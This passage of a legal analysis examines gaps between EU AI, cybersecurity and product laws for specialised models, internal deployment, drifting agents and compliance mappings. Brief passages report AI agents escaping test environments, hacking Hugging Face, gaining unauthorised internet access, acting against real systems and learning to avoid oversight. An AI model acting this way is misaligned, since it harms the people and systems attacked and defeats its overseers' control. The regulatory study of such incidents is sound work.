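General product-safety law does not fill this gap either. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, but Nannini and colleagues conclude that it probably does not cover software sold on its own. Legislators left such software out of the regulation's definition of a product, but included it in that of the revised Product Liability Directive at about the same time. That directive covers compensation after a defective product has caused harm.

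The nearest counterpart is the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks. As Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a model built into such a service meets the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. This comes close to legal cover, but a recital is not binding, and the presumption would not help a developer that sells its model to banks.

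### A biology model outside the definition

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised model can fall outside it however dangerous it is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines this problem using ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters what is known about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins, for example to treat disease. The smallest version is free to download for research, while the two larger ones are available only through the company's interface, which applies a safety filter to requests.

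Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They based this judgement on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The legal question matters even if those researchers are right, because a developer would find this out through a risk assessment, which nobody appears to have a duty to make.

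They then compare ESM3 with the legal criteria:

| Criterion | Where it appears | Does ESM3 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies can build it into many systems | Article 3 | Yes |
| "Significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks | Article 3 | Unclear; it does many tasks, but all concern proteins |
| At least a billion parameters and self-supervised training on a large amount of data | Recital 98, as a sign of generality | Yes |
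| More than 10^23 training operations | Commission guidelines | Yes for the largest version; doubtful for the free one |
| Generates language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines | No, if "language" means human language |
| More than 10^25 training operations | Article 51, for the presumption of systemic risk | No |
| Capabilities or impact equal to those of the most advanced models | Article 51, by Commission decision | Possibly, but the model must first count as general-purpose |

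The language criterion is the strongest ground for excluding ESM3. The guidelines justify it by saying that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that nothing else gives them such a wide range of capabilities. They also list models of weather or physical systems as examples outside the definition. However, Annex XIII of the Act includes biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission may consider when it designates a model. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. The annex gives some support to that reading, but language models can process biological sequences too, so it does not prove that the legislators meant to include models like ESM3.

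Their figure of 1.07 × 10^24 training operations for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, looks wrong. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. For the 771 billion tokens they report, that is about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, far below the guidelines' threshold. The published total fits the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, if it went through the data between two and three times. At the lower figure, the free version would fail both parts of the Commission's test, so removing the language criterion would not be enough to bring it within scope.

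Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the quickest remedy would be for it to read "generality" more broadly and designate the model. They would prefer the Commission to revise the guidelines as well. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose would be more robust, but would take much longer.

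Other EU laws do not appear to close this gap. The export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses cover some biotechnology, but not the weights of biological models, and they would do little about misuse inside the EU. If the downloadable version of ESM3 is a product under the CRA, it has to be secure, but that does not prevent an ordinary user from misusing it. A frontier language model that can operate ESM3 as a tool would still fall under Article 55, but its developer could restrict only that model's use of ESM3.

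### Use inside the company before release

Developers often use a model internally before anyone outside the company can. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in 2026, the evaluator METR found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access. For example, staff may work with a version trained to comply with any request, and an internal research agent may be able to read the company's code and start training runs.

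Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the market, or that put systems into service. The article does not mention putting a model into service. On a narrow reading, a developer that only uses its model internally has no duties under the Act for that model.

Pistillo's main answer relies on the AI system built around the model. A model usually needs tools and permissions to do useful work inside a company, and these make it part of an AI system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the Union. Under recital 97, when a developer builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Article 55 could therefore apply to the model in an unreleased coding agent if the Californian developer gave that agent to its engineers in Dublin.

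This argument is plausible but has two weak points. Its last step depends on a recital, which cannot override an article. It is also unclear how far "in the Union" extends. If only staff in San Francisco use the agent, the developer has not supplied it for use in the Union. But Article 2 also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, so sending the agent's research results to Dublin might bring the system under the Act. It is less clear that the duties on models would then apply.

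The Commission's guidelines are more direct and list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo finds this less persuasive because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exception is narrow because recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To separate the two, Pistillo suggests borrowing a test from EU chemicals law based on scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to study a particular failure would probably be exempt, but an agent that helps build the company's next commercial model probably would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the test is hard to apply to AI because scientific research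 can be very large in scale and a general discovery may later go into a product.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Even if the Act covers internal use, this exemption could exclude the training and testing that precede that use.

The Code goes further than the articles. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using it only if the risks are acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. But the detailed model report is due only around release. Kwon and Casper note that for an internal model the main document is the company's general safety framework, which contains much less information about any particular model.

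According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Whether Article 55 applied to that model depends on which reading of the article is right. On the narrow reading, it did not apply because the model was not on the market. On Pistillo's reading, it probably did not apply either, unless staff were already using the model for their work. On the Commission's reading, the duties begin with the main training run, so OpenAI had to assess and contain the risk from that point.

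Article 55 gives some support to the Commission's view that the duties begin before release, since it refers to risks from a model's development, and a duty to manage those risks would achieve little if it began only at release. But Article 3 excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The two provisions are easier to reconcile if the developer later releases the model, because the Act could then apply to its whole history. The legal basis for applying the duties is weaker if the developer abandons the model after an alarming incident, although a regulator may need the facts most in that case.

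Lawyers are having the same argument about the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Such events are not rare. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

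Whether EU law covers internal use is therefore disputed, so a mapping should record it as unsettled rather than as a gap. A mapping that gives a more definite answer should state which reading of the law it relies on.

### Agents that remember and delegate

An AI agent's behavior can change without an update or an attack. Suppose the Frankfurt bank's customer-service agent keeps a memory of past conversations. Staff approve a few unusually large refunds, the agent stores these as precedents, and after some months it grants such refunds without asking. If a fraudster had planted false precedents, this would be a security problem and the CRA might apply, but here the memory built up through ordinary use.

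Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases for AI agents. An agent's choice among documented tools is expected behaviour if the provider tested it beforehand. Further training on customers' data may be a substantial modification. The hardest case is drift, in which the agent gradually finds new uses for its tools, takes on tasks outside its documented role or learns to avoid oversight. The provider may be unable to tell drift from normal variation.

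EU product law barely addresses gradual change. The Commission's general guide to product rules treats a software update as a substantial modification if it changes the product's functions or performance in an unanticipated way, raises or alters the risk, and the company then supplies the changed product. An agent whose behaviour drifts does not fit this definition, because it has received no update and nobody has supplied it again. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. They recommend saving the agent's tools, memory and operating rules at fixed intervals, comparing its behaviour with that of the version the provider assessed, and reassessing it if the difference exceeds a set limit.

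If the bank's agent passes a document check to another company's agent, which passes part of it to a third, each company may have tested its own agent without anyone having tested the chain. Legal scholars whom Nannini and colleagues cite argue that the AI Act assumes a distinct product with a stable level of risk and fixed roles for the companies involved, and that delegation makes these assumptions less reliable. Researchers also have almost no validated methods for evaluating groups of agents, because results vary with the tools and agents used and are hard to reproduce.

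Technical standards may not solve these problems soon. Under the draft standard on risk management, providers should consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, but the draft cybersecurity standard does not reflect recent surveys of attacks on agents, which came out too late. The Future Society, a think tank, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

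The kind of gap depends on how the agent is used. An agent that assesses loans is a high-risk system, so the duties exist but the methods for meeting them are incomplete. An ordinary shopping or scheduling agent falls under transparency, data-protection and cybersecurity rules, but apparently no EU law requires its provider to show in advance that the agent will not harm people in normal use. If the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer has duties under Article 55, but may know little about the memory and tools another company has added.

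### How widely to read "systemic risk"

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale. Hacker and colleagues show that the word "specific" has at least three possible meanings:

| Reading of "specific" | What counts as systemic | Consequence for Article 55 |
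|---|---|---|
| The type of risk exists only in the most advanced models | Very little, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation | Many of the risks it seems meant to cover drop out |
| The level of risk is much higher in the most advanced models | Help with biological weapons, if the newest models offer much more of it | It covers extreme risks but excludes harms that older models cause just as often |
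| The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it | Potentially also discrimination and false information at scale | It covers many more risks |

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the middle reading fits the law best. According to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities, and the Act identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and computing power. This makes sense only if the term means more than generating ordinary text.

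They criticise the result because a harm can be widespread without being new. An older model that many employers use to screen applicants could discriminate on a large scale, but the harm would not count as systemic if the newest models were no worse. A model could also lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if people use it as before.

The reference to the Union market raises a similar problem. If "market" means only commercial interests, damage to elections or to people's dignity fits the definition poorly. Hacker and colleagues argue that fundamental rights help constitute the Union market, so harm to those rights should count. This reading is reasonable given the Act's aims, though the definition still treats market impact as a separate requirement.

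There is a case for defining systemic risk narrowly. During negotiations over the Code, some wanted it to concentrate on extreme risks, while others wanted equal attention to harms that already affect people. The broader approach would have made it harder for developers to know what to assess and what it would cost. Other critics already find the term "systemic risk" too vague to measure. Hacker and colleagues propose defining it broadly and stating separately which models must meet Article 55, so that lawmakers could spare small companies without implying that their models are harmless.

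A wider reading could require the Californian developer to analyse large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but it would still not cover ESM3 unless the model also counted as general-purpose. Even under the narrower reading, other EU rules address some discrimination. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover recruitment and credit scoring, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess effects on fundamental rights.

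### Duties without a method or an effective check

Some duties are clearly written but difficult to apply or enforce. The high-risk rules for the bank's loan tool apply from December 2027, but by early 2026 only one of the main supporting standards, on quality management, had completed its public consultation. The standards bodies were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026. A provider will have to meet the Act's requirements even if the standards are late, but without them it will have more difficulty knowing what evidence is enough.

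The rules for general-purpose models leave some thresholds undefined. The Code requires a new assessment when a model changes materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the developer decides what is material. An internal model may change almost continuously, with no release to mark when it should be tested again.

The AI Act also does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, an article on OpenAI's failure to file a formal report about an incident known as RubyGems.

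The AI Office has formal powers over AI companies but a limited view of what happens inside them. Cornelißen reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced". But Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Public models at least attract complaints, press coverage and outside research. The AI Office can demand documents, but it first has to know what to ask for, and ordering a recall has no effect on a model that never left the company.

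California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deals with this more directly by expressly covering internal use and requiring developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks every quarter. But Kwon and Casper note that the summaries come without the underlying test results and that nobody independently verifies them.

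## When can the result of a mapping be relied on?

A mapping is reliable only for a particular company at a particular date. It is also reliable only if the mapper has checked whom each law binds before comparing any wording, compared duties at the same level of detail, and distinguished similar duties from those the law treats as equivalent. Other people should be able to repeat the mapping and reach the same grades. Even a correct grade shows only that a law requires something, not that the requirement still works as its drafters expected.

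### Whom the law binds and what it regulates

Online tools that check compliance with the AI Act show how often people skip the first step. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of these tools, selected from 45. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as documentation or test results. They ran six invented cases through each of the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The cases were emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model sold through an API, a spam filter and a model used only for research.

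All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and listed duties. But only four produced reports that identified the user's role, such as provider or deployer, and only two produced reports that identified what was being regulated. If the Frankfurt bank followed a report without this information, it could take on the developer's duties or miss its own.

These tools compare one system with one law. A mapping between two laws leaves more room for error because the role and the regulated object must be established under each. A quick test of a finished mapping is to find a row where the wording matches but the parties differ, such as the duties to assess risk in DORA and Article 55 of the AI Act. If the mapping marks the developer's duty as covered by DORA, the other rows need checking too.

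### The same level of detail

A broad duty can appear to cover almost any detailed one. NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, and a reader could fit every security measure in the Code of Practice under those words. But a reader who compares individual measures will find nothing in NIS2's list that clearly corresponds to the Code's sandboxes for stopping a model from copying itself out, and a national authority might never ask for them.

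Tao and colleagues found a similar problem in the compliance checkers. Nine of the 12 cover Article 51, on whether a model has systemic risk, but only six cover the resulting duties in Article 55. For high-risk systems, ten tools cover the classification rules, but only four or five cover each of the main requirements, such as risk management and human oversight. A tool can therefore appear to cover high-risk AI while leaving out most of the provider's duties. Classification takes only a few questions, whereas checking the duties requires evidence about the company's data, tests and records.

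A mapping is more reliable if it divides both laws' duties into parts that a company could fail separately. If one law requires a specific measure and the other has only a general clause, the mapping should record that the clause might cover the measure and name the authority that would decide.

### Legal cover and resemblance

EU laws often contain a clause stating that they apply "without prejudice" to another law. The AI Act and NIS2 both have such a clause about the GDPR. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* that the clause stops the later and more specific law from prevailing in a conflict, as it normally would. Both laws stay in force, but the clause does not explain how they can apply to the same activity, and a mapper could mistake it for a rule that does.

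Legislators can also settle the matter expressly. Article 95 of the GDPR does this for the EU's rules on privacy in electronic communications, and Wünschelbaum cites a 2025 Court of Justice judgment on its effect. Where those rules cover an activity, a company cannot rely on the GDPR's legal grounds for processing data. DORA expressly replaces a set of NIS2 duties for banks with its own, while Article 12 of the CRA lets compliance with the CRA count towards compliance with the AI Act.

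A row in the mapping should show legal cover only if it cites the provision that creates that cover. A "without prejudice" clause is evidence against legal cover, because it means the company must still comply with both laws.

### Why a coverage percentage misleads

Suppose a mapping compares ten AI Act duties with another law. Six have some counterpart in that law, and two of those six counterparts bind the same company. Complying with the other law doesn't legally count as complying with the AI Act for any of them. Coverage could correctly be reported as 60, 20 or 0 percent, depending on which of these three criteria defines it.

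The result also depends on how the mapper divides the duties. If the mapper splits one of the two same-party duties into six smaller ones, all with counterparts, the mapping has 15 rows, and 11 of them have a counterpart. The share with a counterpart rises from 60 to 73 percent, and the same-party share from 20 to 47 percent, even though the law has not changed and the company has no less work to do. The last figure stays at zero.

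The same happens with the eleven duties compared earlier. The figures below are for a developer that sells an installed application, counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 and is not a critical supplier under DORA.

| Law | Duties with a similar requirement nearby | Duties that the law partly covers and for which it binds the developer | Duties with legal cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA | 9 of 11 (82%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 0 |
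| DORA | 11 of 11 (100%) | 0, though it indirectly covers 3 | 0 |
| NIS2 | 10 of 11 (91%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 0 |

DORA ranks highest in the first column and lowest in the second. It covers nearly every subject in the AI Act, but its requirements apply to banks rather than AI developers.

Companies do use percentages to describe how much two sets of rules overlap. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed the German online bank N26, which described "more or less 90% overlap" between the AI Act's conformity assessment and part of MaRisk, the German supervisor's risk management rules for banks. This is more informative than a similar figure for a developer would be, because both sets of rules bind N26. But it is an interviewee's estimate, with no published list of the requirements compared. It probably describes how much of the paperwork looks alike,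 and it does not show whether the remaining 10% is trivial or contains the protections that matter most to loan applicants.

A percentage can still help a company track its own progress if the rows stay the same. A comparison of laws is safer if it reports the number of rows in each category and names the gaps, because in a percentage a missing test for biological weapons counts the same as a missing form.

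### Current texts and dates

A mapping needs to give the date of each legal text it uses, because even recent work can become outdated. Tao and colleagues write that most of the AI Act's remaining obligations apply from 2 August 2026. That was the plan until the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's timeline, updated on 21 October 2026, now shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

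The tools in the study have the same problem. The team inspected them in September 2025 and kept only those based on the official published text of the Act, not an earlier draft. That test was sensible at the time, but a tool that passed it would be out of date by August 2026 unless its maker had added the amendments.

Some changes affect only one column of a mapping. The postponement did not change what the bank must eventually do about its loan tool, but it means the AI Act's requirements cannot yet replace anything the bank does under DORA. A row should therefore give the start date of each duty as well as the version of the text.

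### Do independent readers agree?

If two competent people grade the same rows differently, a company cannot safely rely on either result. Tao and colleagues give some evidence on how far automated tools agree, though they did not set out to measure this. Given the same question, one of the chatbots wrongly classified an AI system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. Both models are now old, but a user of such a tool may not know which model is running or when it changes.

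In another conversation, a checker first called a system prohibited, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. But an objection might also have changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Tao and colleagues warn that people could learn to describe their systems in ways that produce a more favourable result. A compliance team that hopes to find its duties already covered has a similar incentive, even when it does the mapping by hand.

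The questionnaires, which follow fixed rules, also differed. One classified any use of "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited. Another had a question specifically about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is closer to the legal ban. If a private company used the technology for some other purpose, the first tool could classify that use as prohibited while the second allowed it.

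These examples do not give a rate of agreement, and Tao and colleagues did not try to establish the legally correct answer for every output. Two of them graded the tools' features independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They did not calculate how often they had agreed before the discussion, because the task was small. Tao and colleagues mention AIReg-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act from excerpts of technical documentation. That skill is related, but a model could have it and still be poor at matching the duties in two laws.

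Measuring agreement on a mapping would take fairly little work. Two people would grade every row independently. In a mapping with many gaps, they will often agree by chance, so counting identical grades is not enough. Suppose each marks eight of ten rows as gaps and two as partly covered, and their grades match in eight rows. Agreement is 80 percent, but chance alone would produce about 68 percent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

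When readers grade a row differently, they should find out which part of the duty they disagree about. If one of them overlooked that DORA binds the bank, they can correct the row. If they disagree on whether a file of model weights is software under the CRA, discussion may not help, because the law is unsettled. The row should then give both readings, since a single agreed grade would hide the uncertainty from the people who have to act on the mapping.

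Agreement between readers also doesn't make a mapping correct. Two readers who both use the CRA's 2022 proposal could agree on every row and still cite the wrong articles throughout. Running the same language model twice is an even weaker check, since both runs may repeat the same mistake.

A reliable mapping should state clearly what is unknown. In the 48 reports, an average of 65 percent of sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Some of this caution is justified, because the answer can depend on facts the tool does not have. But the reports often did not distinguish a missing fact from a condition in the law. Tao and colleagues suggest giving the current conclusion, the missing fact and how that fact would change the conclusion. A row in a mapping might read, "Partly covered by NIS2 if the hosted model is a cloud service; otherwise a gap."

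### A law can apply and still not work

All these checks concern what the law requires. A duty can bind the right company, be in force and match the AI Act closely, and still fail to prevent the harm. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that the Cyber Resilience Act is failing in this way because AI agents find and exploit flaws in other companies' products.

The CRA requires manufacturers to manage vulnerabilities, not to sell flawless products. According to Mayoral-Vilches, this approach works only if four assumptions hold:

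| Assumption | How AI affects it, according to Mayoral-Vilches | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill | Agents find many more, so manufacturers must choose which to fix first | Weakened; the CRA can adapt |
| A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale | Agents can find a hidden flaw cheaply a week later | Defeated |
| Attacks that exploit a flaw are rare and noticeable | Automated attacks are constant or leave few traces | Defeated |
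| Manufacturers can fix flaws before attackers use them | Attackers can use a flaw within hours | Defeated |

For example, a security camera might meet every requirement on the day it goes on sale. The next week, an AI agent finds a previously unknown flaw in it. The camera has not changed, so the CRA does not require a new conformity assessment, but anyone with such an agent can now break into it.

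This argument seems to weaken the second assumption without refuting it. The initial assessment becomes less informative over time, but the CRA also imposes continuing duties. The manufacturer must still fix the flaw once it learns of it, and must keep testing the product and updating its risk assessment throughout the support period. Mayoral-Vilches lists several of these duties and even places the CRA closer to continuous risk management than to a demand for flawless products.

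The third is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Constant automated probing would not normally trigger the CRA's reporting duty unless an attack succeeded. But if agents leave fewer traces, manufacturers may miss successful attacks and report too few of them.

The argument is strongest on the risk that attackers exploit a flaw before an update fixes it, because a duty to fix flaws promptly is of little use to someone who has already been attacked. In the public dataset of 3,549 exploited vulnerabilities that Mayoral-Vilches uses, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 68 in 2021, about 5 in 2023 and zero in 2025. The European Systemic Risk Board's June warning supports the same conclusion.

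Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that these data include only flaws that somebody exploited, recently under 1 percent of all recorded vulnerabilities. Most of the fall came before capable AI agents existed, so AI did not cause it, though AI may remove the time that was left. The EU's vulnerability database shows the same trend but adds little independent support, because 1,628 of the 1,632 records also appear in an American catalogue.

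The proposed remedy is to make conformity continuous, with AI agents repeatedly testing and defending a product after its release. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes a product of this kind, the Robot Immune System. In the company's tests, an attacking agent achieved 79 percent of its objectives against an unprotected humanoid robot and 14 percent against a protected one. For a robotic lawn mower, the figures were 75 and 8 percent.

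The company's commercial interest does not make the results wrong, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The protected robots had a firewall and other conventional defences as well as the AI defender, so the results do not show how much the AI contributed. The unprotected robots had flaws that Annex I of the CRA would probably forbid once it applies. Every humanoid in the fleet shared the same built-in encryption keys, and the mower had a service that anyone could reach without logging in. The tests show that badly secured robots are easy to attack and that the company's product helps, but they do not show that a robot that complied with the CRA would fail.

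Mayoral-Vilches makes predictions whose outcomes could settle some of this. One is that by 2028 an EU body will propose taking attackers' growing capabilities into account in conformity assessment or support. The Code of Practice already does something similar for models through its Security Goal.

A mapping therefore needs a separate column for effectiveness, with a date and the evidence. The CRA still partly covers the developer's security duty if the developer sells an installed application. How effective that cover is in 2028 may depend on how quickly the developer can find and fix flaws. It may also depend on how well frontier developers limit the help their models give to attackers, since such limits give every manufacturer more time to issue updates.

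### Should overlapping duties be merged?

Once a mapping shows that two duties overlap, someone will probably suggest removing one. Graux and colleagues found that many of the EU's digital rules are reasonable individually but produce repeated or inconsistent demands when they apply to the same company. They recommend joint guidance and mutual recognition of assessments in the short term, then modest amendments to streamline overlapping duties, including those on cybersecurity, and eventually a more consolidated set of laws.

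Hacker, Kilian and Costas reach similar conclusions from 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society organisations. They define simplification as clarifying rules and untangling overlaps, not as deregulation. In an earlier white paper, they wrote that companies struggled less with the AI Act than with its overlaps with other laws. The software company SAP, for instance, expected to report the same incident under several laws. The interviews can explain the problems but not show how common they are, because the researchers chose participants for their range of views. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported the study.

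Others think the EU has simplified too little or worry that it will simplify too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the AI Act as overregulation and calls the July amendments "more cosmetic than real". Civil society organisations in the interviews wanted to keep the Act's protections and warned against reopening it.

The main objection to merging duties is that two laws may require similar work to prevent different failures. In N26's overlap, for example, the banking rules on risk management are meant to keep the bank sound. A loan tool could predict defaults accurately, protect the bank's money and still treat some applicants unfairly. The bank's risk managers might have no reason to object, so removing the AI Act's version of the duty would leave those applicants with less protection, even if nine-tenths of the documents for the two laws were identical.

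Duties can also differ in timing. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) compares two duties to inform people about online advertising. The GDPR requires a company to inform people when it obtains their data. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to explain an advertisement to the person who sees it, which may be after the platform has used that person's data. If legislators dropped the GDPR notice as a duplicate, people would find out too late to decide whether to hand over their data.

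A practical test is to look for a failure that one duty would prevent and the other would not. If nobody can think of one, the duties pass, and merging them probably does little harm. The requirements in NIS2 and the Code to install software updates seem to pass. The Code's requirement to match security to a model's capabilities does not, because a company could protect its service well enough for its customers while a determined thief could still steal a dangerous model.

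Even where both duties should stay, companies can often avoid doing the work twice. The compliance head of Tiplu, a medical software company, told Hacker, Kilian and Costas that the firm would like to keep its existing audit and have the auditor add the AI Act's requirements to the checklist. This would reduce the number of audits without removing any requirements. Similarly, a developer could use the same security records for NIS2 and Article 55 of the AI Act.

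The case for going further is weaker for frontier developers than for most companies. Graux and colleagues are mainly concerned about small European firms, which find it harder than large multinationals to absorb the cost of complying with several laws. Most of the developers bound by Article 55 are large or well funded. Cybersecurity laws also don't cover most of their safety duties, so there is little duplication to remove.

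### The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act and other laws

The amended AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines with detailed information on how the Act relates to other EU laws, including on consistent enforcement (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 96*). In October 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* that the Commission planned to publish them from around the third quarter of 2026, covering data protection, product safety, online platforms and copyright, among other subjects. The AI Office was drafting them in January 2026, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act*.

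The Commission is also preparing joint guidelines with the EDPB on the AI Act and the GDPR. According to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, the first draft was not yet out in June 2026, and the final version could follow by the end of the year. An EDPB official said that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements could help a company show accountability under the GDPR. A privacy officer at the education company Blackboard pointed out that transparency has different purposes in the two laws. Under the GDPR it lets people exercise their rights, while under the AI Act it can help them trust the technology.

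The joint guidelines may let companies combine the AI Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment and the GDPR's data-protection impact assessment in one document. The EDPB official added that a company that needs the fundamental-rights assessment will most likely also need the data-protection one, but the reverse is not necessarily true. A mapping would have to record this, or a company might assume that completing its data-protection assessment had dealt with both.

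The July amendments added another set of guidelines, due by 1 August 2027, on avoiding duplication between the AI Act and certain product laws. These guidelines concern requirements for high-risk systems, so they will not help a developer with Article 55.

The Commission could announce in the general guidelines that it will accept a NIS2 audit as evidence for part of the security duty. That would save developers work, but it would not give them legal protection. Legislators would have to amend the AI Act for a NIS2 audit to count automatically as compliance with Article 55.
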